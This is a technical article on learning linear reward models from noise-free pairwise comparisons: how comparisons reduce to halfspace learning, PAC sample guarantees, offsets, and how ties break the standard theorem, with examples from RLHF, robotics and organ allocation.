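# Noise-free preference learning as halfspace learning, and what it guarantees for linear reward models

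## Pairwise comparisons, linear reward models and the learning question

A reward model is a function that gives every option a score, so that a computer system can choose high-scoring options or be trained to produce them. The options may be replies from a chatbot, movements of a robot, products in a shop or policies for allocating donor hearts. Economists call the same function a utility function. Developers usually show people two options at a time, record which one each person prefers, and fit the scores to the answers, rather than writing the function by hand. The simplest model they fit is linear. It describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and scores the option by a weighted sum of them. The learning question is how accurately one can infer the weights, or predict people's answers to further comparisons, from a given number of comparisons.

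### Why comparisons rather than scores

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. In an example from Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the more accurate of two replies. Writing an ideal answer is even harder than grading one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that there is no single correct response for a system to copy when the goal is a quality such as tone or harmlessness, but a person can quickly compare two candidates.

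Pairwise comparisons are popular partly because people assume that comparing is easier than scoring, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). Some measurements support this assumption, at least for AI judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two replies was better 87.7% of the time when they compared replies directly, and 74.6% when they scored each reply separately. The gain depends on what the judges look for, since separate scores of general quality were already fairly reliable.

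*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as evaluators, found that pairwise comparisons can exaggerate unimportant differences in style and can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scoring function, linear or not, can reproduce such a cycle.

Pairwise comparisons are also easy to collect, sometimes without asking anyone a question. The recommender system in *IncVNM* (2026) infers them from clicks. It treats each product a shopper clicks as preferred to the next one clicked, and the last one clicked as preferred to every product the shopper ignored, so a list of n products yields n − 1 comparisons.

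### Where linear rewards occur

Linear rewards are best suited to problems where people choose the features by hand. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes each possible allocation system by six outcomes, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. The 26 participants answered about 40 comparisons each, and the fitted weights averaged 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for distance. Each participant's own weights then predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further comparisons. The figure rises to 91.2% if misses of no more than 0.1 in score also count as correct, so most of the misses were small. Language models that read the participants' answers and written explanations did no better than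 the weighted sum.

In robotics, a linear reward usually scores an action a in a situation s by w·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w the weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, score a whole trajectory by adding up the features along the way, with later steps counting for less, and then applying the same weights. A trajectory can therefore be treated like any other option, with a single feature vector. Not all current reward models use hand-chosen features. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general-purpose reward model for robot manipulation on more than a million trajectories, partly through comparisons between them. In product research, which also uses the linear form, *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) designs pairs of products to find out how a buyer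 weighs their attributes.

Linear rewards are used partly for convenience. Many optimisation programs accept only a linear objective, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes, so a non-linear reward may be unusable even after it has been learned. A more fundamental reason to assume some structure is the amount of communication that may be needed without it. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if all we know about two people is that each prefers more of every feature to less, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for the pair can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of features.

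The other main case is language models. To build a reward model, developers commonly take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues write that number as a weighted sum of the features φ(x, y), the vector of internal activations that the network computes for prompt x and response y together. The vector has 768 entries for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Results about linear rewards apply exactly when the developer freezes the layers below the last one and trains only the last. In ordinary practice, though, training adjusts all the layers at once, so the features change along with the weights and the results no longer apply directly.

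Some developers train only a linear reward on top of a frozen model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze a model that reads images and text, and trained a linear layer on one of its intermediate layers. For the smallest model this meant fitting 2,048 weights. Each comparison ranked a caption from the web above an altered copy, for instance one with a single colour word changed, so training needed no human labels. With the largest model, the linear layer matched or beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three benchmarks. The choice of features mattered, since using an intermediate layer instead of the last one gained 5.8 percentage points. In a smaller test, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward on a public set of human preferences, against 62% for a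 fully retrained GPT-2. GPT-2 is a weak baseline by now, but the result shows that a linear reward can pick up a real signal in human preference data.

Theorists rely more than practitioners do on the assumption that the true reward is linear in known features. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), for example, makes this assumption and describes it as widely used.

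### Features, weights and a worked example

The definitions that follow come from Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. A feature map φ turns each option x into a vector of m numbers, each between 0 and 1. The learner knows φ from the start. A linear reward model scores the option by

w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x),

where the weights w are what the learner has to find. The true weights, written w*, are those that govern the person's preferences.

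Ge and colleagues require every weight to be at least zero and all the weights to sum to 1. Under the first condition, more of a feature never lowers the score, so a feature where less is better has to change sign. Zilberstein and colleagues reverse the distance a heart travels for this reason. The condition suits hand-chosen features but fits the activations of a language model poorly, because higher values of a coordinate are not inherently better or worse, and a layer trained on them normally has weights of both signs. The second condition fixes the scale. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves every ranking unchanged, so the learner cannot distinguish w from 10w by comparisons alone and needs a convention to choose between them.

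Take a reward for answers to a factual question, with two features: accuracy first, brevity second. The true weights are w* = (0.7, 0.3). Answer A is accurate but long, with features (0.8, 0.2), and answer B is short but less accurate, with features (0.4, 0.9). Their true scores are

- A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- B: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

The comparison depends only on the difference vector Δ = φ(x′) − φ(x), where x is the first answer in the pair and x′ is the second. If A is first and B is second, Δ = (−0.4, 0.7) and w*·Δ = −0.07, which is B's score minus A's.

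### Noise-free and Bradley–Terry labels

The label y is 1 if the person prefers the second option in a comparison and 0 if the person prefers the first. It is noise-free if it always indicates the option with the higher true score, so that y = 1 when w*·Δ is positive and y = 0 when it is negative. Ge and colleagues settle exact ties with a fair coin flip. In the example, a noise-free label indicates A every time, although A leads by only 0.07.

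The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the answer a matter of chance:

Pr(x′ preferred to x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w*·Δ)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the second option's lead grows. The most common method of training reward models fits this formula to the labels. For answers A and B, the formula gives A a probability of about 51.7% of winning. Under the normalisation above, no gap can exceed 1, so even an answer with the highest possible value on both features would beat one with the lowest on both only about 73% of the time.

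That is far noisier than most people, so many versions of the model multiply the gap by a constant β, which Larian and colleagues call a rationality parameter. At β = 100, answer A wins 99.9% of the time, and as β grows without limit, the Bradley–Terry labels become noise-free.

Noise-free answers must agree with a linear reward in the features supplied, so a person who would give the same answers every time can still fail to meet the definition. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses people who choose which of two patients should receive a kidney and who care only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. Suppose the features are the number of dependents and the years of life the patient would gain. Such a person might prefer a patient with one dependent to a patient with none who would gain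 five more years. If the choice is instead between patients with two dependents and one, and the patient with one would gain five more years, the same person chooses that patient because both patients have dependents. In both pairs, the patient with more dependents has one more than the other and would gain five fewer years, so the difference vector is the same. Any linear reward therefore gives both pairs the same score gap and cannot match both choices.

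Even if this person always gave these same answers, the labels would not be noise-free. A linear reward would fit them perfectly if a yes-or-no feature replaced the count of dependents. Whether labels are noise-free therefore depends on the features as much as on the person answering.

People can also give different answers when the same comparison is repeated. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same kidney-allocation comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, answers changed about 10–18% of the time on average. On uncontroversial pairs in the larger of the two studies, participants made the same choice at least 99% of the time. Treating labels as noise-free is therefore a decent approximation for easy comparisons but a poor one for hard ones.

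### Two goals for the learner

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984, is learning theory's standard way to define when a number of examples is enough. In the version for comparisons, pairs of options are drawn independently from a distribution P that the learner does not know. The learner sees the labelled pairs and returns estimated weights ŵ. An acceptable error ε and a probability δ of exceeding it are chosen in advance. The learner succeeds if, given enough comparisons, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

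Learning can only be "probably" correct because a sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck, and only "approximately" correct because pairs that rarely occur may never appear in the sample. The definition is strong because the same number of comparisons, fixed in advance, must suffice for every distribution P and all true weights w*. Ge and colleagues call the learning efficient if this number, the sample complexity, grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features m.

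What "error" means is still open, and Ge and colleagues study two answers. Prediction error is the probability that the learned and the true weights rank a fresh pair from P differently:

e₁ = Pr( sign(ŵ·Δ) ≠ sign(w*·Δ) ).

The standard here is the true ranking, even where the labels themselves are noisy. A low e₁ is what a recommender needs if it only has to put familiar sorts of products in the right order. Estimation error is the distance between the learned and the true weights. Ge and colleagues mostly use ordinary Euclidean distance and write it squared:

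e₂ = ‖ŵ − w*‖².

This is the relevant error when the weights themselves matter, for example when a hospital wants to publish how heavily its allocation policy weights survival relative to distance.

In the example, the estimates (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2) are equally far from the truth. Each has e₂ = 0.02, or a distance of about 0.14. But the first scores B at 0.60 and A at 0.56, which is the wrong order, while the second ranks them correctly. Unlike e₂, their prediction errors depend on the distribution of pairs. If both features of both answers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first estimate misranks about 5.8% of pairs and the second about 4.9%.

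Without noise, predicting comparisons under a linear reward is the same problem as learning a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. Linear rewards are therefore efficiently PAC learnable when the goal is low prediction error. Ge and colleagues take both points from results of the 1980s.

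## How a noise-free comparison becomes a labelled point for a halfspace

A halfspace learner trains on single vectors, each labelled with its side of an unknown hyperplane, and must label new vectors correctly. A comparison involves two options, so it must first be converted into a single labelled vector. The proof by Ge and colleagues consists mainly of this conversion, which leaves the error unchanged.

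### From two scores to one vector

Subtract the first option's true score from the second's. Both scores use the same weights, so the weights factor out:

w*·φ(x′) − w*·φ(x) = w*·(φ(x′) − φ(x)) = w*·Δ.

A noise-free label therefore depends only on the sign of w*·Δ, which is linear in Δ. The vectors with w*·Δ > 0 form a halfspace, whose boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w*. The learner can discard the two options and keep (Δ, y) as one labelled point. In the earlier example, with the accurate answer A first and the brief answer B second, the comparison becomes the point (−0.4, 0.7) with label 0.

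The subtraction works only because the reward is linear in the features. In the earlier kidney-allocation example, the person made opposite choices on two pairs with the same Δ, so Δ alone did not determine the answer.

### Why the error stays the same

Pairs come from an unknown distribution P. Drawing a pair from P and computing its Δ amounts to drawing a vector from some other distribution, which P induces. Take a source that produces just three pairs of options:

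| First option | Second option | Probability | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.3 | (0.2, −0.3) |
| (0.5, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.2 | (0.1, −0.3) |

The induced distribution puts probability 0.8 on (0.2, −0.3) and 0.2 on (0.1, −0.3). With true weights (0.7, 0.3), the person prefers the second option in the top two rows and the first option in the bottom row. The estimate (0.8, 0.2) gets only the bottom row wrong, so its error is 0.2 whether we measure it over pairs or difference vectors.

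The general argument is equally short. Learned weights ŵ and true weights w* disagree about a pair exactly when ŵ·Δ and w*·Δ have different signs, and this condition involves the pair only through Δ. Hence

Pr over pairs [ŵ and w* rank the pair differently] = Pr over Δ [sign(ŵ·Δ) ≠ sign(w*·Δ)].

The left side is the prediction error e₁, and the right side is the error of a halfspace classifier on points from the induced distribution. Independent pairs also give independent difference vectors, since each Δ depends only on its own pair. So if a halfspace learner receives the points (Δ, y) and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns weights with error at most ε, then those weights also predict comparisons with error at most ε, with the same probability.

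The induced distribution can be lopsided, or concentrated on a few vectors as in the table, because PAC learning requires success under every distribution. Anselm Blumer and colleagues showed in the 1980s that halfspaces are efficiently PAC learnable, which completes the proof and gives the number of comparisons needed. Pairs with Δ = 0 need separate treatment because they are labelled by a coin flip, which no choice of weights can predict.

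The theorem only needs the reduction from comparisons to halfspaces, but the reverse reduction also works. Any vector with entries between −1 and 1 can be written as the second option's features minus the first's. The second option takes the vector's positive entries, the first takes the absolute values of its negative entries, and all other features are zero. For example, (0.2, −0.3) becomes a choice between a first option with features (0, 0.3) and a second with features (0.2, 0). If options with all such features exist, any method that learns from noise-free comparisons can also learn halfspaces through the origin under the same restriction on the weights, so learning from comparisons is no easier.

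The halfspace learner returns a vector of weights that scores single options as well as pairs, so its rankings cannot contain cycles. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer point out in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999) that a general classifier of pairs can produce cycles even when it has the fewest expected errors.

### No offset, and nothing to learn from the order

The boundary of a general halfspace need not pass through the origin, so its classifier is the sign of w·z + b, and the learner must find the offset b as well as the weights w. Comparisons have no offset, because any constant in the reward cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

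Current reward models still often contain such a constant. The models in *CRISP* (2026), a paper on rewarding culturally appropriate replies, compute w·h + b, where h is a language model's activation vector at the last token. The Bradley–Terry training objective depends only on the difference between two scores, so b has no effect on it. The same is true of a constant added to a non-linear model's scores. *OR Else* (2026) trains a small non-linear network on top of a frozen language model with the same objective, and notes that the zero of the reward scale remains undetermined. A developer who plans to reject every reply with a score below zero would therefore be relying on a threshold that the comparisons did not determine.

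If both replies answer the same prompt, any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, has the same value for both. Like a constant, it contributes zero to Δ, so such comparisons provide no evidence about the feature's weight.

Questions about one option at a time do involve an offset. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies people who say only whether a proposed policy is acceptable. In its example, a developer can send each conversation to a cautious chatbot, which gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts, or to a permissive one, which does so for 0.9%. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious chatbot gives a harmful rate of 0.46%. A safety team with a limit of 0.5% accepts this mixture, and a regulator with a limit of 0.3% rejects it. If they care only about harmful replies, both still prefer it to a mixture that sends only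 25% to the cautious chatbot, for a rate of 0.7%. They would also agree on every other comparison, so only accept-or-reject questions can reveal their limits, which are the offsets.

Swapping the two options turns Δ into −Δ and a label of 1 into 0. The swapped pair gives the same evidence about the weights, because w·Δ > 0 and w·(−Δ) < 0 are the same condition. Adding every pair to a dataset in reverse order therefore doubles the number of rows without adding any evidence. Counting the copies as independent comparisons would overstate how reliable the learned model is.

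Classification software often fits an offset b by default, which is a mistake here. With an offset, the model predicts that the second option wins whenever w·Δ + b is positive. If b is positive and the two options have identical features, the model predicts that whichever option is listed second wins. The offset therefore represents a preference for a position. A rater who tends to pick whichever reply appears last would produce such a preference, but noise-free labels cannot, because they depend only on the true scores.

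An offset can keep a model from learning anything about the options when their order is not random. If a dataset always lists the winning option second, every label is 1, and a model with zero weights and a positive offset fits them all even though it ignores the options' features. Without an offset, zero weights would leave every pair tied. Adding a swapped copy of each pair provides no new evidence about preferences, but it does prevent this failure. A model with offset b that fits a pair in both orders must satisfy w·Δ + b > 0 and −w·Δ + b < 0. Then w·Δ exceeds both b and −b, so it is positive, and the same weights fit the pair without an offset.

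### Each label as a cut through the possible weights

Because w·Δ is symmetric in w and Δ, the equation w·Δ = 0 defines a boundary between difference vectors when w is fixed, and a boundary between weight vectors when Δ is fixed. In the second case, the label shows which side of the boundary contains w*. The weight vectors that satisfy every label so far form the version space, and each new comparison either removes part of it or leaves it unchanged.

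With two features and weights that sum to 1, we can write w = (a, 1 − a). The version space begins as the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a single number is unknown. Suppose the person prefers the second option in a pair with Δ = (0.2, −0.3). Then

0.2a − 0.3(1 − a) > 0, so 0.5a > 0.3 and a > 0.6.

In another pair, with Δ = (0.1, −0.3), the person prefers the first option. Then

0.1a − 0.3(1 − a) < 0, so 0.4a < 0.3 and a < 0.75.

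Two comparisons have narrowed the possible values to between 0.6 and 0.75, a range that includes the true value, 0.7. Comparing answers A and B splits this range at 0.7/1.1, or about 0.636. The person prefers A, so the remaining values are those between 0.636 and 0.75.

Each cut corresponds to a trade between the two features. If the second option gains p on the first feature and loses q on the second, the person takes the trade exactly when a is greater than q/(p + q). Only the ratio of p to q matters, so the vectors (0.2, −0.3) and (0.4, −0.6) give the same cut. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this when constructing questions. They choose the direction of the cut, then build two hypothetical outcomes whose difference points in that direction, scaled so that the person can judge it meaningfully. If answers are noise-free, the scaling affects only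 how comfortably the person can judge the difference, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it would also change how often the answer is right.

If the second option is better on both features, every permitted a gives the same answer, so the comparison rules out no values of a. The same is true when earlier answers already determine the result. For example, the cut for Δ = (0.3, −0.3) would fall at 0.5, so a learner that already knows a is above 0.6 can predict the answer without asking.

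It may seem odd that the cuts fall at 0.6 and 0.75 when the boundaries are supposed to pass through the origin. They do pass through the origin in the plane of all weights (w₁, w₂). The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 misses the origin, and the cuts are the points where the boundaries cross that line. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* makes the same substitution for any number of features, replacing the last weight by 1 minus the others:

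w·Δ = Δₘ + w₁(Δ₁ − Δₘ) + … + wₘ₋₁(Δₘ₋₁ − Δₘ).

A constant term Δₘ has appeared, but it comes from the options' known features, so the learner has nothing to fit.

With three features, the version space starts as a triangle, with all the weight on one feature at each corner. Each informative comparison cuts it along a straight line, as Ge and colleagues illustrate. The remaining region is always convex, so the average of any two consistent weight vectors is also consistent. Shi and Knox drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1 and draw the same picture on the surface of a sphere, since only the direction of w affects rankings.

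Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure each cut in bits. A comparison that leaves half of the possible weights gives one bit, one that leaves a quarter gives two, and the bits from successive comparisons add up. If we measure the interval for *a* by its length, the first answer above left 0.4 of the interval, or 1.32 bits, and the second left 0.375 of what remained, or 1.42 bits.

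Both answers were lucky. The opposite first answer would have left 0.6 of the interval and given only 0.74 bits. A learner that considers all remaining weights equally likely can expect at most one bit from a yes-or-no answer, whichever pair it chooses. A teacher who knows the weights can do better by picking a pair whose cut falls just short of the true weights. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner's state needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions.

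If the learner chooses a = 0.65 and the true value is 0.7, it mispredicts only pairs whose cut falls between those two values. If such pairs are rare in the distribution, the prediction error is small even when the version space stays wide.

### Difference vectors since 1973

Researchers used these inequalities to study preferences long before they were used to train chatbots. Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, assumed that each person has an ideal product and prefers whichever product is closer to it, where distance counts some attributes more heavily than others. Their method infers both the ideal point t and the attribute weights v from comparisons.

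This model looks far from a weighted sum, but expanding the square brings it back. For one attribute with value z, the score is

−v(z − t)² = −vz² + 2vtz − vt².

The last term is the same for every product, so it cancels. The rest is linear in the features z² and z, with unknown weights −v and 2vt. Each comparison is again one linear inequality, and linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, can handle thousands of them. Linear rewards can therefore describe someone who wants a moderate amount of something, such as sugar in coffee, provided the features include squares. Because Srinivasan and Shocker's program minimises a measure of misfit instead of requiring a perfect fit, it can tolerate errors, and they reported satisfactory results even with about 20% of the judgments wrong. In the same year they estimated the weights of a plain weighted sum from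 one judge's comparisons.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) applies the ideal-point idea on a line. The preferred point of a pair is the one nearer to the unknown centre, so each comparison shows which side of their midpoint the centre is on. In the case the paper analyses, quality labels on single points give no information about the centre, while comparisons locate it quickly.

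*Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons*, a later work that includes the 1973 procedure as a special case, recommends also asking people to compare pairs of pairs. These answers fit the same scheme. If B beats A by more than D beats C, then w·Δ is larger for the first pair than for the second, so subtracting the second difference vector from the first gives a vector whose dot product with w is positive.

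Machine learning researchers used this method to rank documents. Herbrich and colleagues started from items with ordered grades, such as irrelevant, partially relevant and relevant, and formed all pairs with different grades. They proved that the number of pairs a model puts in the wrong order is proportional to the number of errors it makes when classifying those pairs. This is the finite-sample counterpart of the equality between probabilities in the proof above.

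They then trained a support vector machine, without an offset, on the difference vectors. A support vector machine finds the weights that separate two classes of points by the widest margin. With five grades and at most 45 training items, their method ordered new items better than a standard classifier that treated each grade as a separate class. However, pairs built from a common list share items, so they are not independent, and the PAC guarantee for independent pairs does not directly cover them.

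In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims obtained comparisons from clicks. If a user clicks the first, third and seventh results, we can infer that the third was preferable to the second, which the user saw and skipped, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. Joachims showed that the ranking problem is equivalent to training an ordinary support vector machine on difference vectors. With a couple of hundred training examples, the resulting ranking beat Google's for a particular group of users. The missing offset matters in practice because the preferred result in every extracted pair was lower on the page, so a classifier with an offset could fit all the data by always favouring the lower result.

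*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) still uses the same constraints, to design rewards for tasks where trial runs are costly or dangerous, such as insulin dosing. Language models propose a small set of features. The method then generates outcomes by drawing feature values at random, collects preferences between pairs of outcomes, and, assuming those preferences are noise-free, finds weights by linear programming on the feature differences.

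The method uses the version space to choose questions. For each candidate pair, it computes the smallest and largest values of w·Δ over all consistent weights. If these have opposite signs, some consistent rewards favour one outcome and some the other, so the answer will remove part of the version space. The method picks the pair with the widest such disagreement. In the two-feature example, after the first two answers, w·Δ for A and B could lie anywhere from −0.125 to 0.04, so comparing them is useful. For Δ = (0.3, −0.3), w·Δ lies between 0.06 and 0.15, so the answer is already known.

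Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that noise-free labels are a reasonable assumption when a language model provides them, since the Bradley–Terry model was meant to describe people. In one insulin task, a language model labelled the pairs after reading a realistic description of the goals. The learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories correlated with the true ranking at 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. Both figures are averages over three runs. On one of the traffic tasks, the method did worse than having a language model write the reward directly. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover such results, because it assumes that the training pairs are drawn at random from the distribution on which the model will later make predictions. Here the method chose invented pairs for training, and the test used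 trajectories from a simulator.

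## Pairs with identical features and other ties

The reduction from comparisons to halfspaces fails when both options in a pair have the same features. Then Δ = 0, so w·Δ = 0 for every weight vector w, and every linear reward scores the options as equal. The person's answer gives no information about the weights, and no weights can predict it. In ordinary data, a chatbot may give the same reply twice, two patients may match on every attribute that a hospital records, or cutting replies off at a maximum length may make two different replies identical.

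### A floor under the prediction error

Ge and colleagues define sign(0) as a fair coin flip. Suppose a share p of the pairs drawn from P have identical features. On each of these pairs, the true weights and the learned weights produce independent coin flips, which disagree half the time. The prediction error e₁ is therefore at least p/2, even if the learner has found w* exactly. Always predicting the first option on these pairs does not lower this error, because the true answer is still a coin flip.

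Their theorem is stated for every distribution of pairs and every permitted error ε between 0 and 1. But if 10% of pairs have identical features, no number of comparisons can bring the error down to 1%, and if all pairs do, the error stays at 50%. So the theorem is not true exactly as written. The mistake is in applying a result from Blumer and colleagues that requires the halfspace to fix one correct label for every point. The theorem becomes true if we leave ties out of both training and testing, or label them by a fixed rule instead of a coin flip.

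Ties are common in practice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots and may declare a tie. The median tie rate across pairs of chatbots was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when the two chatbots were close in quality. If users had been forced to choose and had broken these ties at random, the error rate would have had floors of 5.7% and 10.6%. Few of the tied replies can have been identical, so removing pairs with Δ = 0 would presumably have left most of these ties.

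### Counting every tie as a win for the second option

The simplest fixed rule is sign(0) = 1, which makes the second option win every tie. The weights w then give a pair the label 1 whenever w·Δ ≥ 0. The difference vectors labeled 1 still form a halfspace, which now includes its boundary, so the result of Blumer and colleagues applies. Every weight vector, including the true one, gives identical-feature pairs the label 1, so these pairs add no error and the theorem holds for every distribution.

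Under this rule, the labels no longer describe preferences. If two replies x and x′ are identical, the rule makes whichever comes second the winner, so each reply is preferred to the other. The rule also conflicts with the common practice of adding every pair to the dataset in reverse order with the opposite label. Reversing an identical-feature pair gives Δ = 0 with label 0, which no weights can reproduce under this rule.

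Ties between different options cause a subtler problem. With true weights (0.7, 0.3), the difference vector (0.3, −0.7) is an exact tie, because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If we again write the weights as (a, 1 − a), the label 1 implies that a is at least 0.7, and the label 1 for the same pair in reverse order implies that a is at most 0.7. Together, the two answers determine the weights exactly, but only because the rule labels every tie 1. People who have to choose between two things they value equally do not reliably pick the second, and a developer who assumes that they do will draw firm conclusions from arbitrary answers.

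### One identical pair in the training data

The damage from an identical-feature pair depends on the training method. A linear program that looks for weights reproducing every label fails, because it turns the label 1 into the requirement w·Δ > 0, which becomes 0 > 0. Solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so developers usually write w·Δ ≥ 1 and leave the scale of w free, but 0 ≥ 1 is also impossible. One such pair among a million good ones leaves the program with no solution. Programs that allow violations with a penalty, like Srinivasan and Shocker's, still work because the pair adds the same penalty whatever the weights are.

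The perceptron adds Δ to the weights or subtracts it whenever it mislabels a pair. When Δ = 0, the update does not change the weights. However, many versions treat a score of exactly zero as a mistake, so a program that runs until it makes no mistakes would never stop on data containing such a pair.

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. For an identical-feature pair, that probability is one half whatever the weights are, so the loss is always log 2, or about 0.693, and its gradient is zero. These pairs do not affect which weights fit best, but they make the fit look worse. If they make up 10% of the data, they add 0.069 to the average loss, and if their labels are coin flips, they lower the best possible accuracy to about 95%. A developer might wrongly conclude that the labelers were careless.

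### Indifference between different options

Removing identical-feature pairs does not remove ties in which w*·Δ = 0 but Δ is not zero. If the difference vectors follow a continuous distribution, such ties have probability zero, because the tied vectors lie on a hyperplane, which has no volume. With discrete features, they can have positive probability. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features with equal weights, and each option is equally likely to have or lack each feature. A quarter of all pairs then have identical features. In another eighth, each option has one feature that the other lacks, so they also tie. After the developer removes the identical-feature pairs, one in six of the remaining pairs is still a tie, and the error floor is 8.3%. A program can find identical-feature pairs from the features alone, but it cannot find these other ties without knowing w*.

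Forced answers to such pairs can also lead to errors when a learner must reproduce every label. For Δ = (0.3, −0.7), the label 1 requires a > 0.7 and the label 0 requires a < 0.7. Either label rules out the true value of 0.7, and if both occur in the data, no weights are consistent with it.

Ties cause less trouble when training with the Bradley–Terry loss, and can even help. If each of two options wins half the time, the loss on that pair is lowest when the model scores them equally. Random labels on a tie therefore push w·Δ towards zero. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* to stop models from relying on features that happen to accompany good answers, such as length. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the simplified version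 they analyse, DPO amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to difference vectors.

Their method adds pairs that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features, and labels them at random. Suppose a quarter of the training pairs are such ties, and the irrelevant features have five times as much variance in the ties as in the other pairs. By their formula, which assumes small score gaps, the weights on those features shrink to at most 37.5% of their previous size. They also trained a language model to choose hotels. Price, distance and rating mattered, but features such as building age and lobby size did not. When the irrelevant features favored the worse hotel at test time, accuracy was 64.2% after training without ties and 86.7% after training with them. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at about 92%. The researchers knew which features were irrelevant because the hotels were synthetic,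 but this is seldom known for real preference data.

Some ties affect training more than others. For the same simplified model, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both orders are equally likely, the gradient from a tie is proportional to tanh(w·Δ/2)Δ. The gradient is zero when the model already scores the two options as equal, which is always the case if Δ = 0. Choosing ties with large predicted score gaps reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. So did choosing them by an estimate of each tie's effect, which takes more compute.

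### Preferences that the features miss

A person may clearly prefer one of two options with identical features. Suppose the only features are accuracy and brevity, and two replies match on both but one insults the user. Almost everyone will prefer the other reply, yet every linear reward scores the two equally. The labels are not random, but they are not noise-free in the sense defined earlier either, because no linear reward in these features agrees with them. More comparisons cannot fix this, because the features leave out a difference that people care about. The example of the person who cared only whether a patient had dependents showed a similar fault in the features, but in that case Δ was not zero.

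Dropping identical-feature pairs hides this problem. If they make up 10% of the data, a model may score 100% on the remaining pairs while guessing on one real choice in ten. A developer should look at these pairs before discarding them. It helps to show the same pair to several people, varying the order of the replies. If ten people independently choose the same reply, chance is a poor explanation, because ten fair coin flips all agree only about 0.2% of the time.

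Options that differ in practice can share a feature value, and equivalent options can have different values of the same feature. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) considers a kitchen robot whose features include its distance from the stove. If no feature records the stove's heat, standing near a hot stove and standing equally near a cold one have identical features. When the stove is cold, it makes no practical difference whether the robot stands two steps away or ten, although the features differ.

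They solve this by adjusting each feature to its context. They ask people in which of two situations the robot better respects one feature, and people can answer that the situations are equivalent. This answer teaches the system that distance from a cold stove should not count. In simulations, rewards based on the adjusted features needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach a given accuracy as rewards based on features learned jointly from several tasks.

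### Nearly identical options

Only the direction of Δ matters when labels are noise-free, so two options that differ very slightly are as informative as two that differ a lot. But rounding features to two decimal places may turn a Δ such as (0.0002, −0.0003) into zero and lose that information. Solvers can cause a similar loss because they typically accept constraint violations of around one millionth. Rescaling every nonzero Δ to length 1 before training avoids the solver problem. With Bradley–Terry noise, the label for such a small difference would be close to random.

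### Dropping ties or recording them

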